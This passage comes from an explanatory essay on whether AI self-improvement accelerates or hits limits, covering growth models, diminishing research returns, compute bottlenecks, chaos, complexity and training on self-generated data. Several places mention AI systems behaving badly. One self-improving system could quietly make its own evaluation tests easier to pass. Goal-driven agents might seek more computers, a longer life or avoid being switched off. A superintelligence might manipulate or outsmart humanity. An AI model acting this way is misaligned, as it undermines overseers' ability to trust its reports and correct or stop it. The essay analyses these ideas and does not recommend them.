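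An agent may have good reason to stop long before it runs out of improvements. Suppose the chess robot improves at r = 0.7, its research costs 20 a year, and each doubling is worth 100 to it. The first doubling takes a year and costs 20. The eighth costs about 86, which is still worthwhile, but the ninth would cost about 106. The robot should stop after eight doublings, at 256 times its original capability, even though it knows how to achieve the ninth.

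If each doubling were worth 1,000 to the robot, it should go on to the nineteenth. So a stronger incentive can make an agent more capable when only the cost of further improvement stands in the way, but not when further improvement is impossible. If the robot could never exceed 200 times its original capability, it would never complete its eighth doubling, whatever that doubling was worth.

In all three cases, an outside observer might see a robot that used to improve quickly and now hardly improves at all. To find out which case it was, she could give the robot more time, or a larger reward for each doubling, and see whether it improved further.

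### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turns this argument into a series of premises. He considers the most crucial assumption to be the "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, if people can build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build another that is 10% more intelligent again, and so on.

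Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold until superintelligence is reached. If that requires a hundredfold increase, growth of 10% a generation would get there in 49 generations. He also notes that the argument depends on how we measure intelligence, since growth that is proportionate on one scale may not be on another, such as a logarithmic one.

He sorts the possible obstacles into three groups:

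- *Structural obstacles*: machines cannot keep designing better machines. There may be an upper limit to intelligence nearby, people may be unable to take the first step beyond their own level, or returns may diminish.
- *Correlation obstacles*: the ability that grows does not bring other abilities with it. A system might become better and better at programming without improving at science or at making peace.
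- *Manifestation obstacles*: systems could design better successors but don't, because of a disaster, a shortage of resources, a lack of motivation or someone's intervention.

Chalmers considers the third group the most serious, and thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle. A machine might realize that creating a successor is not in its interests, which would make Goal Pursuit false. Structural obstacles could instead make Route Exists or Route Leads Far false. He admits that shortages of resources are hard to classify. If Tomas has no laboratory, it is unclear whether he has a capacity for chemistry that he cannot use or lacks the capacity.

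Chalmers worries about diminishing returns more than any other structural obstacle. He imagines that a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over infinitely many generations, these gains compound to only about 21%. If each gain were instead 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, and so on), intelligence would eventually exceed any given level. The growth model with r below 1 behaves like this second series. So whether diminishing returns limit how far a system gets depends on how fast the returns diminish.

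Chalmers still finds the proportionality thesis fairly plausible. He suggests that a 10% increase in the relevant abilities would probably produce breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. He gives the example of Alan Turing, who he says was only somewhat more able as a designer than an average person, but who designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important.

He also describes a separate argument about speed, which Yudkowsky put forward in 1996 and later disowned. If computers double in speed every two years, and computers do the designing, the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. The argument assumes that β is zero, because every doubling takes the same two years of work from the designer's point of view.

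### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Bostrom wrote about the same two effects in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In Thorstad's presentation, Bostrom's formula is

rate of intelligence change = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort one unit of improvement takes. If we measure improvement in percentages, *A*^λ in the growth model corresponds to optimization power and *A*^β to recalcitrance. Bostrom expects recalcitrance to stay low while optimization power rises. In one of his models, intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months and grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and it approaches infinity at 18 months.

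Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines will come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that growth would then accelerate for long enough to carry them orders of magnitude further. He thinks the claim that it would is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest fish are caught first, and those that remain are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of pharmaceutical research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved, but by the 2000s the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, so the industry needed enormous increases in labour and capital to keep up. Thorstad says research gets harder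 because of the problem itself, not because of who is working on it, although machines may be better than people at managing large stocks of knowledge.

Bottlenecks are another of his reasons. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time comes from parts that we can speed up without limit, the whole algorithm still becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which people are unlikely to make thousands of times more efficient overnight.

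Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities that drive it, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent, which he thinks few people will believe. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

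The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Thorstad also invites defenders to produce a measure that does grow exponentially. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a candidate, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On software and research tasks, it has doubled every four to seven months. But developers were also increasing their computing power and staff exponentially over the same period, so this does not show that the systems could have kept up the pace by themselves.

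Thorstad has a good answer to Chalmers's example of Turing. The example comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy improvements, so it can't show that large gains will continue through many rounds of self-improvement. It also conflates intelligence with skill at design. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

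Thorstad makes a similar criticism of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. One of them is that the first computer emulation of a human brain could be quickly improved, for instance by simplifying how it represents neurons. Thorstad agrees that the first few improvements might come quickly, but he sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns.

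### How progress can speed up while ideas get harder to find

A defender of acceleration can accept everything Thorstad says about fishing. In the table's last row, each doubling makes the next one twice as hard, so after ten doublings the next is 1,024 times as hard as the first. But research output has by then risen 4,096-fold, so the system completes the eleventh doubling in a quarter of the time the first took.

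Thorstad's examples of declining research productivity are evidence about β but not much evidence about λ, because a new drug or a better strain of wheat does not go on to do research. Better chips do help engineers design chips, but people still did most of the work, so the industry had to keep hiring. When the product is itself a researcher, improving it provides the extra research effort. Thorstad's argument that intelligence grows slowly is relevant to λ, since a system that gains little intelligence from better algorithms and hardware may also gain little research output. His bottlenecks also affect λ, by making it fall as the system improves.

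He warns that even a small decline in research productivity compounds into a very large one over many cycles. That is right, but gains in research output compound too. He also acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion already include declining research productivity, so the disagreement is about whether r is above 1 and how long it stays there.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the strength of the feedback from capability to research by the rate at which progress gets harder. He calls the result a reproduction number, like the number of people each carrier of a disease infects. When it is above 1, a small improvement leads to further improvements that add up to more than the original, and when it is below 1, the effects die away. Burtsev shows how the number might be above 1 for a while and then fall.

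In one of Burtsev's models, a given approach to AI can raise capability from 0 to at most 1, and at capability *x* the difficulty grows at a rate of 2/(1 − *x*). If the feedback has a constant strength of 5, the reproduction number starts at 2.5, falls to 1.25 when *x* is 0.5, and reaches 1 when *x* is 0.6. Beyond that point the system can still improve, but its improvements no longer amplify one another. Burtsev does not treat 1 as a final limit on capability, because a scientific advance could open up a new approach.

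He also shows that fast progress is poor evidence that a system has reached the self-amplifying stage. Extra money, people and computers can produce rapid growth even when the reproduction number is below 1. Just after the number passes 1, the amplification may be too slow for anyone to notice.

### Estimates of the returns parameter

Economists have found that progress in older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, slows unless research effort keeps growing. According to Cunningham and colleagues, studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same when they leave out AI's contribution to its own development. Estimates of r for a future in which AI does all the research are more favourable to acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill, using historical data from three areas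 of AI research, arrived at central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large. The lowest of the three central estimates is not far above 1, so a modest error could mean that progress would slow down rather than accelerate.

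These estimates treat research as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. An AI can become more versatile, meaning it can do a larger share of research tasks, or more efficient, meaning it can do more research with the same computing power on the tasks it already handles. Suppose an AI can do 90% of the tasks. If it only becomes more efficient, it has to wait for people to do the other 10%. If it only becomes more versatile, it has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. So each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for acceleration to continue.

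Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In a simulation that drew random values to reflect this uncertainty, progress accelerated by itself in 49% of runs. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of runs. None of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, so the 49% figure mainly reflects uncertainty about that rate. The calculation also leaves out possible shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

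The size of any acceleration is even more uncertain. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates about a 60% chance that AI-driven software progress would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum describes the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation whose specific numbers deserve little confidence. Still, the model explicitly allows for an acceleration that begins but runs out after a few years' worth of progress.

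### Whether today's systems pass the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether AI's contribution to research is already large enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or computers. Their condition is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1.

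They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both triple each year, so the return is 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They assume that a given percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency raises this score as much as the same percentage increase in training compute (the computing power used to create a model). This gives about 6.5 for the third number.

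The middle number must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to increase research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, and reaching the 15% threshold would have taken about a ninefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is probably an exaggeration, and that the effect on research as a whole is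 smaller than on the tasks people do with AI. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

This conclusion is sensitive to their inputs. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9% average. That average, taken over 16 points, could also hide a recent change. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold increase, the recent effect would be about 19% per point. In a note published by METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, two of the paper's authors say that the calibration is very loose and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

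AI companies mostly measure how much of the work AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code by hand to copying short pieces from chatbots, and then to letting coding agents write whole files. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. They also report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

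These are large changes, but a share of the work doesn't measure the rate of progress. If the 26% became instantaneous and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The other staff might also work faster with AI's help, or they might spend the time they save checking its work. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, believe that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

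Other figures come closer to measuring the quality of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Anthropic compared its model Claude Mythos Preview with people on choosing the next step in a research project, the model did better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

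An experiment by METR measured diminishing returns more directly, by comparing how much AI agents sped up the training of a small language model with what it cost. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human labour cost around $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. People were still finding improvements, so the agents' plateau does not mean that the training could go no faster.

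### Computing power, time and other laboratories

Even a very good AI researcher needs computing power to test ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to find out how well research labour can replace computing power. Cunningham and colleagues regard the results as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence points against a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Small experiments may reveal little about how an idea works in a large model, but researchers may get better at extrapolating from them.

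Eth and Davidson (2025) reply in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If that continued, a fixed stock of computers could run more and more experiments. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but not the version in which each new generation of models needs much larger experiments than the last.

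There are organizational limits as well. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees that AI is improving itself but expects progress to look more linear than exponential. He says a researcher gains a lot from running three or four AI agents at once, but few people could usefully direct thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of three hundred tasks a day. He expects AI systems to have the same difficulty directing other agents, because similar models tend to come up with similar ideas. His evidence is mostly his own experience of building models, and he doesn't estimate how much these limits slow progress.

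Progress also takes time that extra researchers cannot remove. A large training run can last three months or more, so it may take that long before a better model can use an improvement. In Burtsev's analysis, extra research cannot amplify an improvement faster than its reproduction number allows in each cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and four cycles a year, the effect of an improvement can grow at most about fivefold in a year.

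Laboratories can also help one another, deliberately or not, by publishing results, sharing software or hiring each other's staff. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories produces 0.6 times as much improvement in that laboratory's next cycle and 0.5 times as much in the other's. The total is 1.1, so improvements grow across the pair, although either laboratory would fall short of 1 alone. How capable an AI can become may therefore depend on how much others share with it, as well as on how good a researcher it is.

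Finally, some algorithms are useful only with enough computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With compute at 100, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. They add that researchers may have found such algorithms because their computing power was growing. An AI with a fixed supply might instead look for algorithms that work well with little computing power, and if it found them, its capability could pass 10,000 without more compute.

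## Limits that no further effort can pass

A hard ceiling is a level of performance that no further effort or intelligence can exceed. An AI can try to get more computing power or find better algorithms, but neither will take it past a hard ceiling. The chess robot had a hard ceiling of 200 times its starting capability, though the example gave no reason for it. Real ceilings can come from the task itself, how predictable the world is, computation, physics or a lack of information. Some are already within reach, and others are so remote that they may never matter in practice.

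### Tasks with a perfect solution

Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 legal positions, and a patient child can learn a way of playing that never loses. If both players know it, every game is a draw. If the chess robot is given the new goal of never losing at noughts and crosses, a better search algorithm can't help it once it plays perfectly. The gain *G* in the test *p* × *G* > *c* is then zero, so no attempt at improvement is worthwhile, however likely it is to succeed.

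*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this game as an example of a task so easy that people already do it almost perfectly. Even a mind of unlimited intelligence could play it only slightly better than we do.

The limit depends on the goal as well as the game. If the robot's goal were to win as often as possible against ordinary people, it would still have something to learn, because even when several moves are equally safe against a perfect opponent, one may be more likely to confuse a tired person.

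Any score with a maximum, however hard to reach, imposes a looser version of the same limit. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that if an agent keeps revising its work, and each revision raises a score that cannot exceed 1, the gains must shrink towards zero. An agent that starts at 0.6 has only 0.4 left to gain, so at most four of its revisions can add 0.1 or more. But the limit applies only to the score, and the agent may keep improving at things the score doesn't measure.

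### Forecasts of chaotic systems

Heninger and Johnson are more interested in tasks so hard that even a superintelligence could not do them well. Their main example is predicting a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially. The time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7 is the system's Lyapunov time, τ. If the initial error is δ, and a forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, then

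length of a useful forecast = τ × ln(Δ/δ).

Measuring a chaotic system's starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by τ × ln 1000, or about 6.9 times the Lyapunov time τ. The next thousandfold improvement adds the same amount, although it is probably much harder to achieve.

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If two balls start on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, the curve of the first disk sends them off at slightly different angles, and they are at least five times as far apart when they reach the next disk. An error in our estimate of a single ball's position grows the same way, by a factor of at least five with each bounce. Once the error reaches about 2 cm, we can no longer tell whether the ball will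 hit the next disk.

| Error in the starting position | Most bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres, about the size of an atom | 11.9 |

Each row is a thousand times more precise than the one above, which lets the forecaster predict about 4.3 more bounces. Heninger concludes that nobody, however intelligent, can predict the ball for more than twelve bounces, because nobody can locate it more precisely than the width of an atom. He gives quantum uncertainty as the fundamental reason. For something as heavy as a pinball, a rough calculation puts the quantum limit some ten million times smaller than an atom's width. But the extra precision would add only about ten bounces, so his conclusion barely changes.

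Weather forecasts have the same difficulty. According to Heninger and Johnson, after about ten days, historical records for a location predict its weather better than simulations of the atmosphere do. Short-range forecasts have improved roughly in a straight line, and they suspect this is because forecasters have been applying exponentially more computing power to a problem that gets exponentially harder. If so, the slow returns to computing power in weather forecasting, one of Thorstad's examples, have a cause that better forecasters could not remove.

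Some people are still much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. Each catch also removes the errors that have built up, so a player who can keep intervening needs to predict only a short way ahead. In the discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues similarly that a capable AI asked to solve a problem would look for plans that do not rely on predicting the unpredictable.

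A chaotic system may also have predictable statistics. We can't forecast whether it will rain in Lisbon on a given day next year, but we can say that January will probably be wetter than July. But Heninger and Johnson warn that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

They also suggest that chaos in the brain may make some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate, though they say the extent of chaos's effect on behaviour is still partly an open question. The forum post *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. People face the same chaos, usually with worse instruments, so a limit on prediction does not by itself protect them from a system that predicts better than they do.

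### Problems that take too long to compute

An agent with perfect information may still be unable to work out what follows from it. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Computer scientists call such problems undecidable.

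Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that improvement is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can correctly tell, for every possible change to a system, whether the change would improve it. But an agent does not have to judge every possible change. It can make only changes that it can test or prove to be beneficial, as engineers do, and accept that it will miss some good ones.

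Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe a related result in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. Under the result's assumptions, a system that only revises itself internally cannot become able to solve problems that are uncomputable for it now, no matter how many revisions it makes. But as far as anyone knows, people cannot solve such problems in general either, so this limit gives us no reason to expect machines to stop near the human level.

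Many other problems are solvable in principle but may take far too long. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* gives the example of searching for a mathematical proof written as a string of 0s and 1s. A computer could check all 2^*n* strings of length *n* one at a time, but for *n* = 1,000, Aaronson says, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer finishes.

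A computer that checks 10^15 binary strings a second could check every string of length 74 in a year. A computer a thousand times faster could reach length 84 in the same time. As with forecasts, multiplying the agent's resources by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the length it can search.

But that calculation assumes that the computer tries every string. Aaronson describes a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel pointed out to John von Neumann that it is far from obvious how to rule out a much faster method. The question of whether such a method exists became the P versus NP problem. P is, roughly, the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly, such as large Sudoku puzzles. Nearly all specialists assume that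 some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it.

People sometimes find faster methods. Factoring an *n*-digit number by trying every possible divisor takes about 2^*n* steps. The best method Aaronson cites reduces the exponent from *n* to roughly the cube root of *n*. Factoring large numbers is still slow, but anyone who assumed that no method could be faster than the first would have been badly wrong.

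Approximate solutions may be much easier to find than exact ones. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case for finding a delivery driver's shortest route through many towns. But a fast method from the 1970s guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, as long as going straight from one town to another is never longer than going through a third. A problem that is hard in the worst case may also be manageable in the cases that people actually want to solve. Researchers have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 points and proved that no route is shorter.

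For other problems, even a good approximation is hard to guarantee. Suppose we have a long list of requirements and many yes-or-no choices. Each requirement involves three of the choices, and only one of their eight possible combinations violates it. If we toss a coin for every choice, we satisfy seven-eighths of the requirements on average. Johan Håstad proved that if P and NP are different, no fast method can guarantee a noticeably higher share for every list, even among lists whose requirements can all be satisfied. So whether an agent can get close to a perfect solution depends on which problem it is solving and how typical its cases are.

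### Energy and speed

The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, does about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second using 700 watts, or 7 × 10^−13 joules per operation. That is enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. If each operation needs to erase ten thousand bits, the chip uses about 24,000 times the minimum energy. Landauer's bound applies only to erasure, so a computer that erased very little could in principle use even less.

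Another physicist, Seth Lloyd, calculated in 2000 that a one-kilogram computer limited only by its energy could do about 5.4 × 10^50 elementary operations a second if all that energy went into computing. Even if each of the H100's arithmetic operations counts as ten thousand elementary ones, the chip is slower by a factor of more than 10^31. Its speed would have to double over a hundred times to reach Lloyd's limit.

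Nobody knows how to build anything like Lloyd's computer, which would be hotter than the centre of the Sun. Practical limits on materials, cooling and electricity will apply long before computers reach his bound. The bound still shows that the accelerating growth curves for self-improvement must flatten eventually, but it allows enormous growth first.

A much faster computer doesn't always achieve much more, though. If Lloyd's computer could check one string per operation, it could search every proof of length 193 in a year, which is still far short of length 1,000. A computer that checks 10^15 strings a second could reach length 74 in the same time.

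### Learning only from one's own output

AI developers already train language models partly on text that models have written. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) argues that a system cannot improve without limit if it has only such text to learn from.

Suppose a model believes that a certain coin lands heads 60% of the time, when in fact the coin is fair. The model generates a huge number of imaginary tosses, and developers train its successor to match them as closely as possible. The successor's best strategy is to believe 60% as well. Mathematically, if the old model's distribution is *Q* and the successor's is *R*, the successor's average error is

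*H*(*Q*) + *D*(*Q*‖*R*).

When a successor is trained to imitate an old model, its loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the randomness in the old model's output, which the successor cannot change. The second measures how far the successor differs from the old model, and it reaches its minimum of zero when the two are identical. So once the successor imitates the old model exactly, this training does not move it any closer to the truth.

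A model that learns from a limited number of its own samples may drift away from the truth. Zenil considers a model that replaces its beliefs in each generation with the frequencies in *N* of its own samples. He measures diversity by the chance that two random draws differ, and shows that the model loses on average 1/*N* of its remaining diversity in each generation. With 100 samples, about half the diversity is gone after 69 generations. Zenil stresses that this result covers simple resampling and does not describe how neural networks learn in general.

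The first version of Zenil's paper went further, claiming to prove that a model must degenerate as the share of outside data in its training falls towards zero. In the revised version, he shows that this does not follow. Suppose a model fits its training data perfectly, and outside data accounts for half of the first update, a third of the second, a quarter of the third, and so on. The share approaches zero, but after 99 updates only a hundredth of the original error remains. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth, and so on, about half of the error remains forever. The error disappears only if the sum of the shares grows without limit, which can happen even as the shares approach zero.

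According to Chen and colleagues, Zenil's result shows that a self-trained language model needs either an "unvanishing stream of external signal" or a way of building explicit models of how things work. That description fits the first version better than the revised one.

Zenil also appeals to the data-processing inequality, a theorem implying that a system's output cannot contain more information about the world than its data and background knowledge did. But a system can become more capable without gaining any such information. A large number already determines its factors, for example, but someone who needs them is much better off after calculating them. Zenil accepts this, and says that extra computation can make previously inaccessible information usable.

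He also tested what outside information adds. A program had to identify each of 48 hidden rules for generating 0s and 1s, starting with the first eight digits the rule produced. In one version, the program predicted further digits and then treated its own predictions as evidence. After fourteen rounds, its accuracy on the digits that followed was 53.8%, little better than chance, and it had identified one rule. In another version, it learned the true value of a randomly chosen digit in each round. It reached 99.0% accuracy and identified 42 rules. When it could select the digit itself, it identified all 48, in about five rounds on average.

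In every version, the program's current rule fitted all the evidence it had accepted, so the program could not have detected its lack of progress from the fit alone. Because this was a simple search program and its outside source was always accurate, we shouldn't expect differences this large when developers train language models.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a small language model that wrote its own mathematics questions. It answered each question several times and treated the most common answer as correct. Accuracy on separate test questions rose until the fourth round of training but had declined by the fifteenth. They report the same pattern of improvement, plateau and decline with five other training methods.

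*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) gives a similar example with an AI judge. Its developers asked it to infer the marking criteria from each conversation instead of giving it fixed ones. The judge got worse because its criteria drifted, even though the answers it was marking stayed the same.

Outside information doesn't have to come from people. Ines can't learn a compound's melting point by rereading her own guesses, but she can learn it by heating the compound. Similarly, Zenil says that a chess program can generate all its own games because the rules still determine who wins. A system that tries to write faster code can time the result, and one that writes proofs can send them to a proof checker. None of these systems is closed in the sense that his argument requires, even if it receives no more human writing.

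Zenil thinks it is harder to see how a system could keep improving across many fields, because it might also have to improve the tests it uses to evaluate itself. It could then make those tests easier to pass without detecting the change. Chen and colleagues describe a system, A-Evolve-Training, that avoided a similar mistake while improving a language model for several weeks without human involvement. Partway through, it detected that its own development score was reaching record highs while an external score had stopped moving, and it began to treat high development scores as a warning sign. It could do this because it had an external score, which a closed system would lack.

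### Mistaking a method's limit for a hard ceiling

A system that stops improving may have reached a hard ceiling or only the limit of its current method. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found that in 401 software development sessions that used AI, programmers changed less and less code from one saved version to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools showed the same pattern, so they could not tell what caused the decline.

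Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that an agent's limit can move even if nobody retrains the underlying model. A coding agent may be able to rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding software that provides its tools, tests and instructions. For example, it might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, which would let it check repairs that it could not check before. They assume that an unchanged model still has some ultimate ceiling, but they don't know how high it is. They propose an experiment to find out how much the scaffold matters, but they have not run it.

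Chen and colleagues report that in controlled studies of AI systems that search for new algorithms, success depended heavily on the scaffold, which is the software around the model. This included how the scaffold divided the computing budget between many quick attempts and fewer thorough ones.

A low score on a test may come from the model or its scaffold rather than a hard limit. In the test ARC-AGI-3, players have to figure out how unfamiliar games work. The best AI systems scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, but people can solve all the games, so the low scores did not come from a limit in the task itself. If a system scored close to 100%, the test could record almost no further improvement, but that would reflect the test's scoring range rather than a limit of the system.

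Some limits can't be passed. No new scaffold will let an AI predict a pinball's path for a hundred bounces. We know this because we can calculate how fast the errors grow, but the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 came with no comparable argument that a better system would fail.

A hard ceiling on one task is also not a ceiling on overall capability, which covers many tasks. Heninger and Johnson say there are undoubtedly many tasks where AI could do far better than people. Showing that AI cannot greatly exceed human capability in general would require finding low ceilings on most of the tasks that matter, including indirect ways of getting the same results, such as building a roof instead of forecasting next month's weather.

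### Goals that leave nothing to gain

A low ceiling on an agent's final goal is different because it can leave the agent with no reason to become more capable. The robot whose only goal is never to lose at noughts and crosses may be able to become an excellent chemist or programmer. But if it already plays perfectly, neither skill would help it achieve its goal, so Goal Realization is false for this robot.

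An agent can also lack a reason to gain capability when success is out of reach. Suppose it wants only to predict where a pinball will be after a hundred bounces. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would let it predict about four more bounces, but it still couldn't predict the ball's position after a hundred. If it knows this, it has no reason to buy better instruments.

A small change to a goal can restore the reason to become more capable. A robot whose goal is to draw as many games of noughts and crosses as possible could use more computers, more electricity and a longer life, even though it will never play any better. A robot whose only goal is never to lose has no use for them, because it would not lose a game even if someone switched it off. The low limit on how well it can play also removes its reason to become more capable at anything else.

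## The argument that every goal leaves the same routes open

A robot whose only goal is never to lose at noughts and crosses has no use for chemistry, but few goals require so little capability. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible could use chemistry, faster computers and better algorithms, and so could an agent that wants to cure as many diseases as possible. Yudkowsky and Armstrong have given the best-known arguments that neither goal would limit the agent's progress. If they are right, an agent's final goal affects how it uses its capability but not how much it can gain.

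### Aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky asks us to suppose that aliens come to Earth and credibly offer a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out what to do. We would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for one that produces a lot. We would keep growing and eating food, because starving people couldn't make paperclips. We would probably also pay for research into mining and metallurgy.

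An agent that makes paperclips because it wants them, rather than for pay, has the same two questions to answer. The answers are also the same, since the number of paperclips in a tonne of steel doesn't depend on why anyone wants to know. So if paid people can find a good plan, an agent with the same abilities can find it too. If the plan includes studying physics or designing a better computer, those steps help the agent as much as they would help us.

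Yudkowsky argues that an agent whose goal is to make paperclips would not need curiosity to study electromagnetism. If studying it leads to more paperclips, an agent that understands this as well as we do will study it. He is answering the objection that an agent without curiosity would study only paperclips and fall behind people who find electromagnetism interesting. Anyone who says this, he replies, is claiming to know a better way of making paperclips than the agent does. Curious people do sometimes stumble on useful things nobody was looking for, but an agent that knew this could set aside a tenth of its time for reading at random.

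### As tractable as its goal

Yudkowsky's slogan is that goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals". In the weak form of his thesis, some possible agent is good at making paperclips because making paperclips is a tractable problem. In the strong form, the agent also need not be twisted, inefficient or confused about itself, and it can make paperclips at least as well as we would if aliens paid us to make them.

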